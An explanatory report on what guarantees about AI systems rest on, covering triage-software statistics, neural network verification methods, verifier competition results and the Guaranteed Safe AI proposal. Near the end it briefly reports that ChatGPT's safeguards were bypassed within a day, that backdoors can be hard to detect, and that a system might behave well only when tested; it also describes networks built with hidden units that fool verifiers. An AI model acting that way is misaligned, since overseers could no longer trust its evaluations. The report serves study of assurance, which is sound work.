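# Guarantees for AI systems: what can be proved, measured and trusted

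## What a guarantee about an AI system says and rests on

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim that the system will behave acceptably under stated conditions, together with evidence that other people can check. Engineers have long given such guarantees for bridges, aircraft and some software. Guarantees are harder to give for systems that learn their behaviour from data. People also use the word for anything from a mathematical proof down to a good score on a test.

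Every guarantee has five parts, whether or not its author spells them all out. The claim is the statement being guaranteed, for instance that a piece of hospital software rarely misses a bleed in the brain. The specification makes the claim precise by defining what counts as a bleed, what counts as a miss and how often "rarely" is. The operating conditions are the range of inputs, users and surroundings for which the author makes the claim. The evidence may be a proof or a set of measurements. The assumptions are what must be true for the evidence to support the claim, for example that next year's patients will resemble the ones in the test. Some developers set out all five parts in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

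### Three guarantees for one program

Radiology departments already use products like the one in the bleed example. These are neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of numbers adjusted on example data) that check CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of such networks. The commercial systems flagged 89.9% of the scans with a bleed (their sensitivity) and left alone 95.1% of the scans without one (their specificity).

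A manufacturer could offer a hospital any of these guarantees:

1. For each of 1,000 listed scans, no change of up to 1% in the brightness of its pixels alters the network's answer.
2. Among trauma patients at this hospital, the software misses between 6.4% and 19% of bleeds, with 95% confidence.
3. On 800 scans from this hospital, 100 of them with a bleed, the software flagged 89 of the 100.

The miss rate comes from *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which tested one commercial product and found a sensitivity of 88.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 93.6%. The other numbers are invented.

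The brightness guarantee concerns a property called local robustness. It covers every input in an astronomically large set, so a single counterexample makes it false. It can also fail if the verifier, the program that produced the proof, made rounding errors or analysed a slightly different network from the one the hospital runs. The guarantee still holds if the network misses a bleed in the original scan and in all its near copies, so even a network that never flags anything satisfies it. It doesn't cover a scan taken with the patient's head tilted, because a tilt changes many pixels by far more than 1%.

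The miss-rate guarantee has the general form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the highest failure rate the claim allows and δ is the risk that the sample was misleading. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure rate itself as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure rate = Σ O(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

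The sum adds up O(x), the probability that scan x turns up in use, over every possible scan for which the network's answer N(x) differs from the true answer f(x). For a miss rate, it includes only scans with a bleed. Nobody knows O or f, so a sample of past patients stands in for O and radiologists' readings stand in for f. The guarantee is therefore false if later patients differ enough from the sampled ones, or if the radiologists were wrong often enough. It can also be false by chance, since a method with 95% confidence produces a wrong range about one time in twenty. A single missed bleed does not disprove the guarantee. Tight guarantees need a lot of data. To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 bleeds without a single miss, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05.

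The bare test result is false only if somebody miscounted or mislabelled a scan, because it covers only 800 scans that the hospital has already read. To apply it to the next patient, a reader has to know how the hospital chose those 800. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that 62.7% of the patients studied at one emergency centre had a bleed, and warns that its predictive values may not carry over to more ordinary settings. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 92.1% wherever it runs. About 95 in 100 flags would then be right at a centre where 62.7% of scans show a bleed, compared with about 37 in 100 at a hospital where 5% do.

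### Why learned systems are harder to guarantee than ordinary programs

Formal verification means checking by mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. For an ordinary program, Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* writes this as M ⊨ P, meaning that the program M satisfies the property P. P might be that the program never deadlocks, so its parts never all end up waiting for one another. Where the surroundings matter, a description E of the environment is added, giving E, M ⊨ P, and the proof is then only as reliable as E. For a learned model, Wing rewrites the problem as D, M ⊨ P, where D is both the data developers have and the data the model will later be given. She sees two big differences from the older problem. The model and many of its desired properties are probabilistic, so tools made for yes-or-no logic no longer suffice, and the result now depends heavily on D.

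P is hard to write down for a network that reads scans, because nobody has defined a tumour or a bleed in terms of pixels. If anyone could, there would be little need to train a network. Developers have a collection of labelled scans instead. A specification normally fixes the right answer for every possible input, while labels fix it for a finite number of scans, and two radiologists may disagree about some of those. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by specifying the whole system and leaving the network's own task undefined. For example, they can state exactly that an emergency brake must keep a car at a minimum distance from any object, without defining a pedestrian. This helps less with scans, because a requirement such as "a radiologist looks at every bleed within ten minutes" still depends on a definition of a bleed.

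Wing concludes that verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized". Even a formalised property may be wrong for the task. In her example, a network that detects cars on the road should give the same answer whether or not a car has a dent in its side, but a network that inspects cars at the end of a production line should give a different answer when there is a dent.

The model M is no easier to work with. In an ordinary program, a person wrote each rule and can explain why it is there. A network's rules come from training, and Wing compares the result, roughly, to a structure of if-then-else statements that no person would be likely to write. Engineers usually cope with large systems by checking the parts separately and then checking that they fit together. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a testing standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,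 describes this as difficult for many AI systems and calls formal verification of large models "not generally achievable". Bensalem and colleagues argue that conventional systems can, with effort, reach ultra-high reliability because they have specifications, and that machine-learning models are unlikely to reach it.

The data, D, can change after a system is built. A hospital buys a new scanner, or begins to take patients from another district, and its scans no longer look like the ones in the training set. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data that the system receives in use. Alhasan and colleagues found sensitivity 7–8% lower in real clinical use than on benchmark data. To prove anything about future scans, somebody has to describe them in advance. Wing points out that this can be circular, because the description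 needs assumptions about unseen data, quite possibly the same ones that went into building the model. Requiring the property to hold for all conceivable data would not solve the problem, since a model is only meant for the data that the world actually produces. She suggests checking the description separately with statistical tools, or starting from one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step. In notes from a lecture with the same title, Wing (2025) still lists how to specify unseen data as an unsolved problem.

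### The guarantees on offer

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the types of guarantee available and one or two weaknesses of each. The report came out of a February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania between researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems and colleagues from neighbouring fields.

Worst-case guarantees come from formal verification tools and hold for every input in a set, even the most extreme. The brightness guarantee is one example. Another standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to prevent collisions between unmanned and other aircraft, for which researchers prove that certain ranges of inputs lead only to acceptable outputs. The participants named two weaknesses: the tools scale badly, and the proofs need assumptions about the environment. Some also worried that designers who exaggerate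 the worst case will build systems so cautious that they are less safe. For example, software that flags every scan never misses a bleed, but it leaves the radiologist's reading list unchanged.

Probabilistic guarantees state that a property holds with a certain probability. They suit complex systems and uncertain surroundings better, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs. According to the report, the methods are also brittle under distribution shift. Engineers find these guarantees hard to combine with the verification of the ordinary software around a model, which doesn't allow for a component that is sometimes wrong. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, provides guarantees of this kind.

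Part of the checking can be done while the system is running. A monitor compares the system's behaviour with a stated property, a shield blocks actions that would violate it, and guardrails filter inputs or outputs. These checks lack ground truth. When the network doesn't flag a scan, no one yet knows whether the scan shows a bleed, so a monitor can only detect signs of trouble, such as a scan unlike any in the training data. A monitor can also be too strict. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that warns about every input makes the network safe but reduces its performance.

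According to the report, testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, though the participants still thought them crucial where failures have serious consequences. By that standard, the result on 800 scans is a guarantee only in a loose sense.

### Verification, validation and fitness for purpose

Verification is checking, by proof or other means, that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. NIST quotes ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, which defines validation as confirmation that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". A validator, unlike a verifier, therefore has to know the user and the setting. A system is fit for purpose when it does its intended job for the intended people in the intended setting.

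The vocabulary is not yet settled. AI developers often use "validation" to mean data curation or model tuning, and the US Food and Drug Administration tried to clear up the confusion in draft guidance, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. In August 2026, NIST was again asking for comments on the definitions, this time for the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

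Suppose now that the hospital's specification requires the brightness guarantee and 85% sensitivity on an agreed test set. Software that meets both requirements may still be unfit for use. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), studied a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network performed far worse on patients without a drain, who were still waiting for treatment, than it did overall. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) confirmed the pattern in two datasets: the model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the X-ray was labelled as showing a pneumothorax. This error is especially harmful in triage because it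 favours patients whom doctors have already treated.

The problem persists in newer networks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on particular diagnoses in models that handle images and text together. A similar problem appears in head scans, where research algorithms in the pooled studies by Alhasan and colleagues caught 90.9% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 74.9% of epidural bleeds, which lie just under the skull.

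Software can also detect bleeds accurately but make little difference to patients. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a study by Bark and colleagues of one commercial detector on 2,306 head scans. More than four in five of its flags were correct, but only 17 of the 139 patients in the timing analysis gained half an hour or more. All 17 had routine scans, and none went on to emergency surgery. Such software has made a large difference elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The most likely explanation for the different results is how long scans wait at each hospital without the software, which no analysis of the neural network would reveal. The US regulation, in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*,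 accordingly calls for measures of triage, such as the time until a clinician reviews an image, as well as diagnostic accuracy.

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by an international forum of medical device regulators, sets out separate steps for testing a device and judging the results. The manufacturer validates the model on separate data, verifies that the finished device meets its requirements, and evaluates the device clinically, with its intended users and workflow. The judgement of whether the measured performance is good enough comes after these steps. It depends on how dangerous the condition is, whether a later step would catch an error, and how much happens automatically based on the output. A sensitivity of 89% may be enough for software that reorders a list which a radiologist reads to the end, but it would not be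 enough for software that sent patients home.

A hospital or anyone else weighing such a guarantee needs to know whether it still holds when conditions change, whether the people who work with the system understand it well enough to notice its mistakes, and how to check that the system is fit for its purpose. No one kind of evidence settles all three questions. This report starts with mathematical proof, the strictest kind, first for single networks and then for their effects in the world and the software around them. It then covers statistics, controlled experiments on AI systems and on the people who use them, records of systems in use, outside review and, last, expert opinion. Roughly, the evidence in this order becomes less exact and closer to the conditions in which people use these systems.

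## Mathematical proofs about a neural network

Testing cannot establish the brightness guarantee because it covers every change of up to 1% in each pixel of a scan. Even if each pixel could take only three values, a 512-by-512 slice would have 3^262,144 versions to test. A verifier instead starts with a range of values for each pixel, calculates which outputs the network could produce from those ranges, and reports the property as proved if none of those outputs violates it.

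Most verifiers are designed for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. If no unit switches between these states inside the region, the network is a single linear function there, and its smallest and largest values are easy to find. Units that do switch make those values hard to find.

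### How a verifier covers a whole region

Two inputs and two ReLU units are enough to show the three methods that the leading verifiers combine. Take the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

with x1 between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.9. These are all the inputs within 0.4 of the point (1, 0.5) in each coordinate. Think of y as the network's score for "bleed" minus its score for "no bleed", so that the answer stays the same wherever y is positive. The claim to prove is that y stays above 0.1.

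**Interval bounds.** The verifier pushes the ranges through the network one step at a time. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and the difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.7 to 2.3 and 0 to 1.3. The lowest conceivable y is the bottom of the first range minus the top of the second:

y ≥ 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6

This is true but doesn't help prove the claim. Reaching −0.6 would require x1 to be 0.6 in the first unit and 1.4 in the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it ignores that both units share the same inputs.

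**Linear relaxation.** The verifier can keep that fact by writing its bounds as formulas in x1 and x2. The first unit is always active here, so it equals x1 + x2 exactly. The second can switch, because its range includes zero, and the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below the ReLU. For a unit whose input z runs from l to u, that line is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −0.3 and u = 1.3 this gives

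ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.8125 (x1 − x2 + 0.3)

and therefore

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.8125 (x1 − x2 + 0.3) = 0.1875 x1 + 1.8125 x2 − 0.24375

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. That is much better than −0.6 but still below 0.1.

The example needs only a line above the ReLU, because the second unit has a minus sign in y. For a unit with a plus sign, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. Good verifiers search for the α that gives the tightest bound. In a deep network, they substitute such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until the bound is a formula in the inputs alone.

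**Branch and bound** completes the proof by splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is at least zero, the second unit equals x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 − x2 is negative, the second unit is zero, and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. The two cases cover the whole region, so y is at least 0.2 everywhere.

The bound is also exact, since y equals 0.2 at the point (1, 0.1). If the claim were that y stays above 0.3, that point would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network once. In a larger network, the verifier repeats the procedure, bounding each case, closing those that pass and splitting the rest again.

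A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Splitting on the ReLUs makes these methods complete.

### Why exact verification is hard

In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every unit, which produces 2^n linear subproblems for n units, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not limited to one method. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve all of them quickly.

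The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has a form like "a or b or not c". The network's inputs range from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each input x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. One output adds up the clause units, and another adds up these expressions. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some setting of the inputs makes both outputs zero. Proving that no setting does this also proves that the problem has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast.

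Verifying a network usually takes less work than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. Often, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds fixed the state of all the others. Even so, one property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more.

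### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound has to work through the inside of a network, and its cost can double with every unit it splits. Randomized smoothing avoids this by proving something about a different classifier, built from the network by adding noise. The user makes many copies of an input x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every input within a distance R of x, where

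R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. The idea behind it is that shifting x a little shifts the cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of each answer can change only by a limited amount. R is an ordinary straight-line distance across all the pixels together, whereas the brightness guarantee limits each pixel separately.

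The method scales because it only requires running the network. It works for any architecture and takes as much computation as running the network once for each copy.

We can only estimate p_A, by running the network on noisy copies of the image. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is then at least 0.9931, because 0.9931 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.001. Taking p_B to be at most 1 − p_A gives R = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. The formula is a theorem, but this lower bound on p_A has up to a one in a thousand chance of being too high, so the result holds only with high probability. Even 10,000 unanimous answers would raise R only to about 0.80. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier,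 which needs many runs for each answer, but not the original network.

### What verifiers settled in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing if it gives up or runs out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost and scale the points so that each benchmark, a group of related tasks, counts equally. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half form the regular track.

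The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won both years. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

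The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It settled 3,108 instances, and the organisers, who include Bak, recorded no wrong answers from it. PyRAT came third, with 2,679 instances settled. An older verifier from Bak's group, nnenum, came eleventh.

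Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the splitting contributes. It omits branch and bound by design and only searches for counterexamples, then tries linear relaxation. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the regular benchmarks.

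| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
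| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become faster on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. Properties that once took days to check now have a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, and three tools settled all 186 instances.

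A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the largest network, though some of those instances change only a single pixel, and left more than a third unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many units can switch state within the input region and which functions the network uses besides the ReLU.

The 94% figure depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network. Nearly a third of the regular instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also tune them, often by removing instances that are too easy and choosing regions that a verifier might be able to handle.

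### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Many of the networks for which verifiers find proofs were trained with a method called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on example inputs. Certified training also computes bounds for a small region around each example and adjusts the network to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. This tightens the bounds that the verifier later uses.

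Konstantin Kaulen, who runs the competition with Ladner and others, trained six image classifiers in this way and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. Ladner and colleagues published the results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification. A permitted change of 2/255 means each colour value, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, can move by up to two steps. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

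| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

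In the first row, the verifier could not certify 17.5% of the images even though the network classifies them correctly. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 percentage points of this. For the remaining 11% or so of images, a change too small for most people to notice alters the network's answer.

The second row shows how timeouts affect the results. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if the property were true in every case that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell without a faster verifier. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images.

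Certification greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Raising the permitted change from 2/255 to 8/255, which is still faint, lowers the standard network's accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19%. A hospital would have good reason to prefer an accurate network without a proof to a certified one that is wrong far more often.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A proof is only as reliable as its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what its author intends. For a neural network, that includes the verifier, a large program that changes quickly. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, which its author attributed to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples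 as well as false proofs, but only a false proof would give a user unwarranted confidence.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network, but the organisers accept a claim of proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

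Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so that the right answers were known in advance. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it. A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof for a second, simpler program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for one verifier, Marabou. The competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs in the longer term.

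Even if a verifier makes no mistakes, its proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network.

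In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how far the two versions of a network can differ. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and hid units in it that react to the precision or order of the computer's arithmetic. On a graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but 0.11% when it received them one at a time. They built five such networks and tested each verifier on four of them. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two.

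This matters most when the person who supplies the network has a motive to cheat. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a safety margin like the 0.1 in the worked example will normally cover them. A buyer who gets both the network and its proof from a stranger can't assume the errors are that small. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier would need to model the exact precision and order of operations on the machine that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, take a related approach by verifying the network's program code, including its floating-point arithmetic.

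The same problem affects the competition. Its earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, in one fixed software environment, to count against another tool's proof.

### Whether the proved properties matter in use

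A common objection to these proofs is that they prove the wrong things. For image classifiers this is largely right, because a tilted head, a new scanner or a missing chest drain is not a change of 2/255 in each pixel. Small pixel changes matter when somebody may tamper with the input on purpose. Tampering is a real concern for a malware filter but a minor one for a head scan.

Proofs about more realistic changes to images have so far covered only a narrow range of those changes. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves, a change every robot encounters, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark, on distribution shift, uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit and tests whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of this benchmark's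 72 properties and refuted the other eight, but the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate.

The objection is much weaker where a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. A region of inputs is therefore a set of possible encounters. One property that Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 networks, is that the network never advises that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead. The proof covers every point in the region, whereas an earlier programme of 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a bad answer between the simulated points.

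Even here, somebody has to decide whether the property is the right one. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The proof method correctly showed that 35 networks violated this property. The researchers later put the fault in the specification and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

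Controllers, which steer a machine from moment to moment, are another good candidate for proof. The cersyve benchmark requires safety properties to hold across the whole range of states a system can be in, not just near a few chosen examples. The best tools settled all 12 instances, half of them with proofs. The networks have two to six inputs. The proofs depend on a description of how the machine moves, so they also involve certificates and models of the physical world.

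Text is harder because a word can't be changed by 1%. The safeNLP benchmark therefore represents the meaning of sentences as numbers. It starts with medical queries and questions in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and adds variants of each sentence with misspellings, changed words and full paraphrases. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains all the points for a sentence. The property to prove is that a small classifier gives the same, correct answer at every point in the box. A chatbot could use such a classifier to recognise when it must disclose that it is a machine.

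The best tools settled all 1,080 instances and found counterexamples in 662, or 61%. It is hard to say how bad that is, because some of the counterexamples may be harmless points in the box that match no sentence anyone could write. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. The benchmark is a serious answer to the criticism that verifiers only study images, but its guarantee is about boxes of numbers, and the evidence linking those boxes to sentences comes from testing.

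*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that limited real-world validation was one of the field's persistent gaps, along with scale.

### How far this is from frontier language models

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) discuss the gap in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, under the heading "Verified Models Are Not Real Models". Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is about a thousand times more than the largest network in the competition, and over a million times more than the networks in its ViT benchmark, which are the ones in the table above most similar to language models. Those transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The team behind NeuralSAT began publishing on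 the verification of large GPT models in 2026, but no tool has come close to proving a property of an entire frontier model.

Faster verifiers would not be enough for language models. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that even identifying and formalising the properties worth proving is harder for these models, and that researchers mostly look for their weaknesses by experiment. Local robustness requires only that a classifier's right answer for an input stays the same, but many different texts may be good replies to the same request. Nobody can write a sensible requirement such as "the model never helps anyone to build a weapon" as a condition on the model's output numbers. For now, proofs can cover small components placed around a language model. For example, safeNLP's designers suggest a verified classifier that screens requests before they reach the larger model.

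## Mathematical proofs about what an AI system does in the world

The proofs described so far cover only a network's output. Whether an output such as "brake at half strength" is safe depends on what then happens to the car, so a proof that the car never hits anything also needs a mathematical description of how the car moves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general proposal for AI safety. Dalrymple wrote it at ARIA, the British research funder behind the Safeguarded AI programme, with 16 co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeannette Wing.

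### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that violations never happen or an upper limit on their probability. The AI system can stay a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

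Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models from scientists | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
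| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
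| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

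Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 adds less to level 9 than it seems to, because people can trust a formal proof without reading it. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, and people can read that program.

One system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people nearby. People are the hardest part to model because an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case.

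### Why tests may not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on tests alone. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Somebody could plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to find. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

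The more general problem is distribution shift. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure. Even if driving conditions stay the same, this only rules out failure rates above about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. The rate may also rise once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to routinely change its surroundings in this way.

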